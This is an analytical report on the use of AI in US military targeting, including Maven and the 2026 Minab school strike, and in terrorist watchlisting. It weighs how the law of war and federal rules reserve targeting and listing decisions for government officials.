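Suppose an American command wants to stop an enemy from firing rockets at a port, and the rockets may be in a warehouse a few miles inland. The joint targeting manual divides targeting into six phases. Making the checks on facts and law a separate step, for a total of seven, makes it easier to see who is responsible for what.

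1. Objectives. The commander, acting on orders from the president and the defense secretary, decides that the rocket fire must stop and sets limits on how to stop it. Language models can summarize and draft planning documents, but the commander signs the guidance.
2. Development and nomination. Analysts look for places that matter to the rocket force and build a file on each, covering where it is, what the enemy uses it for and what stands nearby. AI does most of its work here. Vision models from several companies mark objects in images, and Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the results with other intelligence. A subordinate command or staff section then nominates the warehouse.
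3. Vetting and legal review. Intelligence staff check that the file is accurate and current. Targeting staff check the warehouse against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the no-strike list, which covers protected places such as hospitals and schools. Maven can now flag records that conflict. A military lawyer advises but does not approve.
4. Weapon choice and collateral damage estimate. Specialists choose a weapon and use government software to estimate how many civilians its blast would reach. Maven can propose the weapon too. If the estimate exceeds a set number, the decision goes to a more senior commander.
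5. Approval. The commander, or an officer holding delegated authority, approves the target. No vendor signs anything.
6. Strike. A unit plans the mission and fires. Its members must call off the attack if they learn that the warehouse is not a military target.
7. Assessment. Analysts compare images from before and after, a job that vision models can share, and report what the strike hit. The commander decides whether to strike again.

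The pickup truck in the drone video would go through the same steps in minutes, and one officer might handle several steps. A planned target like the warehouse usually gets more time, but its file may be years old when someone uses it.

The officer who approves a strike need not be very senior. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security staff said that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authority required for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Officials still make the decision, but a junior commander may have fewer people to check the file.

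### What Maven takes in and produces

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognize objects in drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described the current system at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system collects radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data and merges them into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike a given target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use.

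Staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping inside a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Planning this way also takes far fewer people. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work comparable to what some 2,000 had done in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the other 1,980 were presumably copying coordinates between systems, a task worth automating, but any of them might also have noticed that a file was wrong.

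Palantir owns the Maven platform, but the government owns the databases that identify each building. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the government, has run much of the Maven program. Maven can't correct outdated database entries by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg. If the official record lists a school as a barracks, the platform may display it as one, however well the software works.

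### Language models in the Iran campaign

Official statements about the 2026 campaign are fairly general. US officials confirmed that AI processed intelligence and helped analysts identify potential targets, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials say that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide on strikes.

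Press reports are more specific, but they differ on what Anthropic's Claude does. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

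Part of this disagreement may be about words. A point of interest becomes a proposed target when an analyst nominates it. Claude was in effect developing the targets if analysts nominated nearly everything it turned up, but they were using it more like a search engine if they discarded most of it. An auditor would want to know how many suggestions the analysts rejected and why, which neither the official statements nor these press reports establish.

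### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168, which some news outlets give as the total killed and others as the number of children killed. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack and reported that more than 100 children were killed, but there was still no final count.

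The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the military's initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list.

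The error was years old. The school building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. By 2026 the school had its own website, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a legitimate target because of its earlier use. Some analysts had noticed the walls, the separate entrances and a playground, but their observations never reached the main targeting database, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

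Senior commanders bypassed flags in military databases warning that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date, and approved strikes, according to CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. Two of the article's sources said the commanders bypassed the flags for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

Whether AI played any part is disputed. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed humans. According to EconoTimes's summary of a later Bloomberg report, people involved in the internal review said that the school was among the sites Maven recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Nobody in that account says Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus,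 a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts can all be true. People failed to update the record, and Maven may then have passed the mistake along faster than staff could check it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment.

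The evidence that people failed to keep the record up to date is stronger than the evidence that Maven made things worse. Military planners have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building as a target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and databases still didn't show that the embassy had moved. To determine what Maven contributed at Minab, an investigator would need to know whether the school was already on a target list before Maven recommended it, whether the screen showed the age of the intelligence, and how long anyone spent reviewing the target.

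That information may be in the Pentagon's inquiry, which it had not published by October 23. Central Command received an initial report in April. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts would normally have reviewed all the relevant intelligence soon after such a notable strike, but leaders had not ordered that review by early July, according to Cohen. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the later delay came from failures that went back years and needed further examination.

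The UN mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission did not find that anyone knew the building was a school. It called the failure to find out "beyond mere negligence" and judged the United States reckless, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*.

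According to the published evidence, officials made every formal decision at Minab, so checking only whether a contractor had approved the target would have revealed no problem. The policy letter's requirement that officials be able to judge the work for themselves is more useful here, because a commander who overrides a warning about outdated data and has no other source can't properly evaluate the recommendation.

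### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed allegations about rushed approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack. In April 2024, they reported on Lavender, which they said scores people by how likely they are to be militants. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, the main sources on Lavender, said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war.

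One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work. The sources said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would be wrongly marked as militants. Two sources said the army had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

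The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers assess expected civilian harm separately for every strike.

The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described a tool that found new suspects by their resemblance to known militants. The officer added that people made the decisions. There is less disagreement about Gospel, because the army has said that the system helps produce targets quickly and that its recommendations go to a human analyst. The dispute is mostly about what that analyst does. A written rule requires an independent examination, but that does not prove that an officer with 20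 seconds carried one out. The officers' accounts come from only a few people and do not establish how every unit worked.

According to the reports, the army's own intelligence staff developed Lavender. If so, an American-style ban on private companies doing such work would have changed little, because Lavender would have played the same part in the decision.

### What the law of war asks of the person deciding

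The main duties are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined that treaty but accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

Distinction means attacking only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Software can supply much of the evidence for this, such as images of trucks carrying rocket crates into a warehouse. It may have trouble with a bakery that feeds both soldiers and families, because someone has to judge how much the bakery contributes to the fighting.

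Precaution includes doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancelling an attack when the facts change. Lawfare argues that American forces could have violated the law at Minab if they failed to take necessary measures such as keeping no-strike lists up to date. A careless mistake is not automatically a war crime, but according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness or intent. What counts as feasible depends on the tools available. If software can compare this month's satellite image with one from 2013 in seconds, a commander has less excuse for skipping the comparison.

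Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the warehouse holds 200 rockets, and the software estimates that a strike would kill four civilians at noon or one at midnight. The software can recommend midnight, but someone has to decide whether one civilian's death is excessive compared with the loss of 200 rockets. Lives and rockets have no common unit, so no measurement can settle how much each matters.

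A command can require a general's approval for any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. This is a sensible way to route decisions, but a strike below that number can still be unlawful. For example, four expected civilian deaths may be excessive if the strike targets rockets that don't work, because destroying them would bring little military advantage.

Commanders judge proportionality inconsistently, and a model trained on past decisions might treat similar cases more alike. But it would do so by applying a valuation of civilian life that no official had chosen and that would be hard to find in its weights. The FAIR Act's definition of an inherently governmental function covers "value judgments" in making decisions for the government, and deciding how much weight to give civilian lives seems among the clearest examples.

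### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. American officials have described the policy's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" as deliberately flexible, because a mine, a missile and a ship's defensive gun need different kinds of control.

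The directive's procedures are stricter than that phrase suggests. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces field them. The reviewers consider whether the weapon will work as intended against an adapting enemy and whether people can understand and stop it. If a software change alters how a weapon operates, the military must test the weapon again. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

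Some weapons don't need that review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships from sudden or mass attacks by targeting objects such as missiles. Maven doesn't need it either, because recommending targets doesn't make software a weapon. Some of the department's most senior officials must therefore approve a drone that picks its own target, but they don't have to approve a platform that proposes a thousand targets to a tired staff. The department can change the directive without Congress, so anyone relying on it should confirm which version is in force.

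Article 36 of the same protocol separately requires legal review of new weapons. The United States conducts these reviews under its own rules. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), by a lawyer at a defense technology company, argues that one review is not enough for AI because updates and retraining can change what a system does. It also points out that long before a commander sees a product, engineers make many of the choices that determine whether it can comply with the law.

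### Which targeting steps officials must keep

The policy letter does not classify these steps, so the table classifies them using the letter's tests. It counts work done by a vendor's software as contractor work wherever the vendor controls the settings.

| Step | Reserved for officials | Closely associated | Ordinary support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Setting aims and limits | Drafting options | Running planning software |
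| Development and nomination | Deciding what to nominate | Finding and describing candidates | Storing and delivering imagery |
| Vetting and legal review | Certifying the facts and legal status | Flagging stale or conflicting records | Keeping databases online |
| Weapon choice and damage estimate | Judging proportionality | Calculating harm and proposing weapons | Maintaining the software |
| Approval | The whole decision | Preparing the briefing | Transmitting the order |
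| Strike | Ordering, firing and calling off | None in combat | Repairing aircraft |
| Assessment | Ruling on civilian harm and further strikes | Comparing images | Archiving records |

The policy letter's list includes commanding forces and combat, so it covers approving a target and carrying out the strike. It also covers setting objectives, which is part of command. Officials don't need to apply the nature-of-the-function test to these steps, though all three would meet it, because the use of armed force is one of a state's most clearly sovereign powers.

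As with a price memorandum, a contractor may draft the vetting of a target, but an official must approve it. A vendor's model may detect no civilian visitors at a warehouse for a month, but an official must certify that the warehouse is a military objective. The official also needs an independent source to check the model's finding.

Whether to reserve nomination for officials is more debatable. A commander can still refuse a nominated target, so nomination doesn't commit the government to anything, and the discretion test alone would allow a contractor to do it. The argument for reserving it is practical, because when a war opens with a thousand nominations, later reviewers have little time and tend to assume that someone has already looked. The commander at Uruzgan in 2010 also relied on what earlier steps had passed on to him. Requiring an official to sign each nomination at least ensures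 that one person has opened the file before later reviewers are short of time.

Closely associated work still needs the letter's extra oversight. For targeting software, this means an official approves the definition of a military vehicle and any change to the threshold for marking one. Target development is also a critical function, so a command must still be able to build target files when Maven is down.

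### Weapons that fire without a fresh approval

A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 20 seconds after the crew detects it 6 kilometres away. A person might have time to approve one shot, but not 12 shots at 12 missiles. Since around 1980, navies have therefore used guns such as the Phalanx, which can track and fire automatically.

The policy letter's remedy for a shortage of time, replacing contractors with government staff, doesn't help when no human is fast enough. The reserved decision has to come earlier, when the captain chooses to switch on the automatic mode in a particular place and against particular kinds of object. The letter makes a similar exception for choices within a range that officials have set and continue to oversee. An official should also approve the criteria for recognizing a missile, and the crew must be able to stop the gun.

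Acting earlier does not guarantee sound judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software. Defensive systems deserve more latitude than offensive ones because the threat is immediate and the targets are usually machines, though a targeted aircraft may be carrying people.

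Some weapons choose a target after launch. Israel's Harpy drone circles an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. An officer can decide in advance to attack any air-defense radar in a given 10-kilometre square over the next two hours. A radar of a known military type is strong evidence that its owner is a military force, so the drone applies a distinction between military and civilian targets that the officer has already made. The officer still has to estimate which civilians might be near any radar in the square.

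If the drone instead looks for armed pickup trucks, its recognition software is effectively deciding who is a combatant. It may mistake a long pipe on a farmer's truck for a weapon, and nobody will see the truck before the drone hits it. Some vendors' terms prohibit such uses of their models, but a government should have its own reason to refuse them. Launching a weapon is an officer's decision about a particular target only if the officer can predict what the weapon will attack and who is likely to be nearby. The Harpy can meet that standard in a well-chosen area. The truck-hunting drone would meet it only in a place where the officer had good evidence that there were no civilian trucks, such as a closed military airfield.

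### Can AI targeting spare civilians?

People without AI make terrible targeting mistakes, and some look preventable. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list loaded. Shortly before firing, the crew sent the coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, and the staff there did not notice that they matched the hospital's. A simple program without AI could have compared the two sets of coordinates in less than a second.

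In a 2022 study for the research organization CNA, Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski examined how AI might address common causes of civilian harm, such as mistaking civilians for combatants and failing to notice civilians near a real target. That August, the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools to minimize risk. The department then hired about 166 people to work on the problem, according to Lawfare. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year, though they mostly favoured the program and were judging what might have happened.

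The Minab strike gives this argument some support. A model that compared old and new satellite images could have detected the playground. After the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes so that Maven can reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones, according to The Yeshiva World. The command also added open-source information and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets. Some defense officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence will cause deadly errors.

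The evidence so far that AI spares civilians consists mostly of past mistakes that AI might have caught, not a measured fall in civilian deaths. It is also stronger for software that checks targets than for software that produces them. If better checking cuts the share of strikes that hit the wrong place from 2 percent to 1 percent, but faster planning raises the number of strikes from 1,000 to 3,000, wrong strikes rise from 20 to 30. A department trying to show that its AI spares civilians would have to publish its error rate, the number of strikes and the number of civilian deaths.

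## Placing people on watchlists

One agency nominates a person for the US terrorist watchlist and another accepts or rejects the nomination, much as with buildings on a target list. But the evidence often concerns a person's intentions or associates, which are harder to check than the use of a building. Listed people also rarely learn that they are on the list, so an error can last for years without anyone complaining.

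### From nomination to the airport

The FBI runs the Threat Screening Center, which maintains the list. According to GAO, a name goes through these steps:

1. Nomination. An intelligence or law enforcement agency proposes the person. Only the FBI can nominate someone for purely domestic terrorism.
2. Consolidation. For international terrorism, the National Counterterrorism Center keeps a classified database called TIDE, which holds identifying details and the evidence against each person. It shares names from TIDE with the Threat Screening Center.
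3. Listing. The Threat Screening Center makes the final decision to accept or reject the nomination.
4. Export. The center sends parts of the list to other agencies. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), for example, gets the names of people to stop or search at airports.
5. Encounter. A passenger, visa applicant or driver resembles someone on the list, and staff work out whether they are the same person.

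The usual standard for listing is "reasonable suspicion" that the person has engaged in terrorism, is doing so or intends to (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Preparing for terrorism or helping others commit it also counts. This standard is lower than the probable cause that police need for an arrest. Under the government's 2013 guidance, which The Intercept published the following year, a hunch was not enough, but concrete facts were not necessary. One part of the list doesn't require even reasonable suspicion. It holds people with a connection to a suspect, and agencies use it mainly to screen visa and immigration applicants.

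To be placed on the No Fly List, a person must also pose a threat of attacking an aircraft, the American homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of committing a violent act of terrorism that they are capable of carrying out. Americans on the list cannot board any flight to, from or over the United States. People on the Selectee List can fly after extra screening.

Companies supply staff for several of these steps. In August 2026 Amentum advertised for an analyst to search Defense Department data for possible terrorists, write nomination reports to a production schedule, and develop the department's recommendations for the No Fly and Selectee lists. In 2024 Acclaim Technical Services sought analysts to make quality-control recommendations on nominations. Integral's 2024 advertisement, *Intelligence Analyst SME 4 SPU*, was for work supporting the Threat Screening Center itself. These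 advertisements don't show who signs a nomination. But if one company's analyst drafts it and another's checks it, the official who accepts it relies on contractors for both the case against the person and the review of that case.

### Size, errors and removal

The U.S. terrorist watchlist grew from about 120,000 names in 2003 to about 2 million in 2023, according to CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people*. The great majority are foreigners. GAO left the number of listed Americans out of its public report because agencies consider it sensitive.

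In 2025 the Terrorist Screening Center became the Threat Screening Center and began adding members of cartels and gangs that the government had designated as terrorist organizations to the watchlist, according to an FBI release in Punjab Outlook, *The Terrorist Screening Center Changes Name to the Threat Screening Center*. *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists that year. The new designations drove the increase, so it isn't evidence of more plots.

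The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs an inquiry program for travellers who think they are on the list by mistake. Americans and permanent residents sent it about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023, and GAO found that only 289 had anything to do with the watchlist. Their outcomes were:

| Outcome | Inquiries |
|---|---|
| No change | 171 |
| Removal from the list | 88 |
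| Mistaken identity, the person was never on the list | 21 |
| Move to a less severe part of the list | 9 |

Of the 268 inquiries from people who were on the list, 97, or 36 percent, led to removal or a milder status. That isn't the error rate for the whole list, because people with a good case are probably more likely to complain, and some entries were justified when the center made them. But it suggests that errors and outdated entries are common enough to need regular review. Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023) reports that the center lacked the staff to audit every file regularly.

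Americans whom an airline turns away can ask the government for more information. It may confirm that they are on the No Fly List and, where possible, give reasons. They can then send in evidence and appeal to the head of TSA. Nine people asked for this information in the same period. By its end, one had been moved to a less severe list and eight cases were still open. Only one appeal reached the final stage, and it failed. In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations, including that the agencies set deadlines for answering inquiries. By August, 23 of the recommendations were still open.

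### What an error costs

In November 2004 an FBI agent accidentally put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List by misreading a nomination form and ticking the wrong boxes. Two months later police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport. The government let her fly home but then revoked her visa, and she could not return. She sued in 2006, and the agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. In 2014, after a trial, a federal judge ordered the government to correct the error in her records and everywhere it had been copied.

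A simple program could have caught this mistake by asking the agent to confirm an unusual choice. But finding it was slow, because the government fought the case for eight years and spent much of that time claiming that the reasons for her treatment were secret.

In Latif v. Holder, thirteen Americans and permanent residents challenged a redress process that would neither confirm that they were on the No Fly List nor tell them why. A federal judge in Oregon ruled in 2014 that this denied them due process, since people cannot answer evidence they have not been told about. The government then created a fuller process for Americans on the list. An appeals court upheld it in 2019 as applied to the remaining plaintiffs, even though the government still withheld some of its evidence.

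In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a lawsuit over the No Fly List to continue after the government had taken the plaintiff off the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents told him in Sudan that he could get off the list by becoming an informant. The government removed him in 2016, while his suit was under way, and argued that the case was moot. It promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The Court held that this was not enough, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for doing the same things. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful.

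These cases all concern the No Fly List. Courts have given less protection to people elsewhere on the watchlist. In Elhady v. Kable (2021), an appeals court ruled against citizens who had faced repeated searches and delays at the border. It held that the delays didn't deprive them of a constitutionally protected liberty and that the government hadn't publicly damaged their reputations.

Such suits would be harder if a model played a part in the listing. Ibrahim's lawyers found the error by questioning the agent. If a model's score had led to the listing, they would have needed the model's logs and saved versions, and the government might have claimed that those were secret too.

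### Where software already flags and scores people

The best public evidence is the list of AI uses that DHS must publish each year. The January 2026 edition had 205 active uses, according to the figures in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement was the most common purpose.

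At the border, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses its Automated Targeting System to check travellers against law enforcement and intelligence records. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* calls the system a "decision support tool" that applies risk-based scenarios. Mehrotra's *Code, financial, policy, procurement, use, and other records* quotes a DHS statement that CBP also uses AI in risk assessments at ports of entry. Neither document shows how much of the scoring a vendor controls. The score can affect travellers who are not on a watchlist because, as Just Security points out, officers may carry out intrusive inspections of people whom the system rates as high-risk.

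CBP also uses AI to search social media for threats and for grounds to refuse entry. DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* states that an officer reviews the results and that they are not the sole basis for a decision. One vendor is Fivecast, whose Onyx software collects public posts and highlights possible risks, according to 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*. CBP said it did not use Onyx to vet people or assess travel applications. The inventory includes a tool that searches visa applicants' records and uses facial recognition to detect fraud.

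Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has gone further in using vendors' products to find and assess individuals. Palantir's ELITE uses language models to extract addresses from warrants and criminal records, and officers decide which of the resulting leads to pursue. According to Lawfare, Palantir also has a contract for ImmigrationOS, which combines government and commercial records to help ICE choose whom to pursue. From 2019, ICE gave some immigrants a "Hurricane Score" from one to five for the risk that they would disappear while their cases were pending. The factors included past violations, time in the monitoring program and whether the person had a travel document, according to a DHS letter that Fortune (2024) describes. ICE has since retired the score, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

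There is less evidence of AI use in terrorist watchlisting itself. In March 2026 the FBI asked companies for information about predictive software for the Threat Screening Center. Reason obtained the document, and its *Minority report* (2026) describes the project as "pre-crime policing" and connects it with the administration's interest in domestic dissent. The passage it quotes is less definite. In it, the FBI asks for a system that compares new data with existing records to predict where "additional relevant information" might be. That could mean finding the missing birth date of someone already on the list or finding new suspects who resemble old ones. The request also doesn't show that the FBI bought any such software, and the FBI declined to comment.

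Xcelerate Solutions advertised for an analyst to "nominate or enhance" watchlist records for ICE. Klippenstein (2026), in *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort*, infers that ICE is building its own watchlist, which could come to include protesters. DHS denied running a database of domestic terrorists, and ICE's acting director told Congress that no database was tracking citizens. The advertisement is good evidence that a contractor works on nominations, but it doesn't show who is on the list.

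### When DHS treats a tool as high-impact

Under White House policy, an AI use is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Such uses need testing, monitoring, trained staff and a way to appeal. Agencies presume that law enforcement uses are high-impact, but officials can decide otherwise. DHS did so for 46 of its 205 uses in January, often because the software only supported a decision that a person made.

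ELITE was one of them. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* explains that the tool supplies only addresses and that officers check them before acting. That is a fair argument if officers do check. But the address determines which door they knock on, and if it comes from a nine-year-old warrant, another family may live there now. The entry doesn't give the share of addresses that officers reject.

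DHS rates Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records, as high-impact. The app was already in use in January, although ICE had not finished assessing its effects or set up an appeal process. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* summarizes a 404 Media report that the app misidentified one woman twice during a raid. ICE has called the app's results "definitive", and an officer who accepts that description has no reason to look at the woman's documents.

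DHS published an updated inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline for meeting the minimum safeguards. The update filled in most of the missing information, but CBP downgraded an identity-checking tool without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards.

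The inventories also leave out classified tools. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that the 2024 edition covered 198 other uses. An inspector general's audit found weaknesses in the department's oversight and reporting of AI, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025) describes growing concern in early 2024, when Shah's organization began researching the department's AI, about how little information the public had on these tools.

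### Ten threats among a million people

Suppose a government screens a million travellers, ten of whom are real threats. Its software detects 99 percent of real threats and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else.

| | Real threats | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 10 | 999,990 |
| Share the software flags | 99% | 0.1% |
| People it flags | About 10 | About 1,000 |

The software flags about 1,010 people, and roughly one in a hundred of them is a real threat. If the government listed all of them, it would put about 1,000 innocent people on the list to catch ten dangerous ones.

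The software in this example classifies 99.9 percent of travellers correctly, and a vendor could honestly advertise that figure. A program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.999 percent of them and would catch nobody. A single accuracy figure is therefore almost useless for deciding whether to act on a flag. The agency needs to know what share of flagged people turn out to be threats.

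The vendor's 99 percent would also be hard to verify. Real terrorists are so rare that a test might include only ten, and missing one would cut the detection rate to 90 percent. A vendor could test on people already on the watchlist, but that would measure how well the software reproduces past listings, including the mistaken ones. A model that looks for people who resemble existing entries has the same weakness.

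The same software would be very useful for deciding which travellers to investigate. About one in 100 flagged travellers is a threat, compared with one in 100,000 of all travellers. An analyst who spent 30 minutes on each flagged person would finish in about 505 hours, or 13 working weeks, but nobody could review a million travellers that way.

Screening a smaller group also helps. If investigators first narrow the million to 10,000 people with a plausible connection to a plot, and all ten threats are among them, the software flags about ten real threats and ten innocent people. Even then, if everyone flagged went on the watchlist, about half the people on it would be innocent. The improvement comes from the investigators' earlier work, which the software's accuracy figure doesn't measure.

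### What automation can do better

Some of the worst watchlisting failures happened because nobody connected information the government already had. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner carrying nearly 300 people to Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria, and his name was in TIDE, but nobody had nominated him to the watchlist. State Department staff misspelled his name when they checked whether he had a visa, and at first didn't find it. Software that tolerates spelling errors could have found the visa in seconds and shown an analyst the father's warning beside it.

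In June 2026, 28 officers and experts from 11 countries collected 108,076 images of faces from jihadist propaganda. Within five days, AI agents and scripts had helped them remove duplicates and poor images, leaving 6,362 to run through facial recognition. According to Interpol's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026), the operation has so far identified 126 suspected foreign fighters, and trained officers reviewed the AI's output. Interpol's account doesn't include the number of false matches, but removing duplicates is tedious work that software does well, and a mistake there doesn't put anyone on a list.

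Software could also apply the criteria more consistently. Two analysts may read the same report differently, and one analyst may be stricter on some days than on others. A program could compare their nominations and show a supervisor where they disagree. If the program made the decisions itself, it would also repeat its errors in similar cases.

A model may be most useful for cleaning up the existing list. Reviewing 2 million entries at 30 minutes each would take a million hours, or about 500 people working for a year. A model could search for entries with no recent evidence, conflicting birth dates, or a closed investigation, and send those to a reviewer first. Each review would take half an hour, even if the entry turned out to be valid, and might end years of needless searches for someone wrongly listed.

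### Where a lead becomes a listing

Putting someone on the No Fly List is a reserved decision under either of the policy letter's tests. Only a government can bar someone from flying on every airline, since an airline can refuse passengers only on its own planes. The decision also takes discretion, because an official must judge whether the facts amount to reasonable suspicion, and the listing then commits TSA to stop the person.

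Other listings are less clear, but their effects together seem significant enough to meet the FAIR Act's test, which requires only that a function significantly affect a person's "life, liberty, or property". These effects include repeated searches, trouble with an immigration application, and a warning to police to approach with caution. A contractor could cite Elhady to argue that a few hours' delay doesn't affect anyone's liberty, but the court in that case was interpreting the Constitution, not the FAIR Act. Both federal lists of reserved functions also include hearings on matters of personal reputation. It would be odd to require an official for a hearing, where the person can answer, but let a company decide in secret that someone is a suspected terrorist.

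A nomination is harder to classify, because the Threat Screening Center can reject it. But in 2013 the center rejected only 4,915 of the 468,749 nominations agencies submitted, about 1 percent, according to a government court filing. That rate is old and doesn't show how carefully reviewers checked, and the Congressional Research Service notes that "nomination" includes any proposed change to a record, even a deletion. Still, when the center rejects so few nominations, the official who nominates someone has largely made the decision. Contractors can gather the records and draft the report, but an official should judge the evidence and sign.

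A vendor's model can produce leads, because a lead only suggests that someone deserves a closer look. A flag is more than a lead if it has consequences for the person, such as an automatic visa refusal, before an official has considered the case. The flag also can't be the evidence for a nomination, because a score of 0.91 doesn't describe anything the traveller did. The official needs to see the facts behind the score, such as a payment or a message, and where they came from.

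Matching a traveller to an existing entry is closer to clerical work. Private airlines compared their passengers with the No Fly List until TSA finished taking over the job in 2010. Their false matches repeatedly delayed Senator Edward Kennedy in 2004, because his name resembled a suspect's alias. The FAIR Act's exclusion for ministerial work doesn't fit perfectly, because the work must also be "internal", and stopping a traveller isn't. But if officials set the rules, such as requiring the same name and date of birth, the company or program applying them has little discretion. Matching faces takes more discretion, because someone must choose how similar two faces have to be.

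| Step | A vendor or its model may | An official must |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Find a possible connection and show its source | Decide whether to investigate |
| Nomination | Gather records and draft the report | Judge the evidence and sign |
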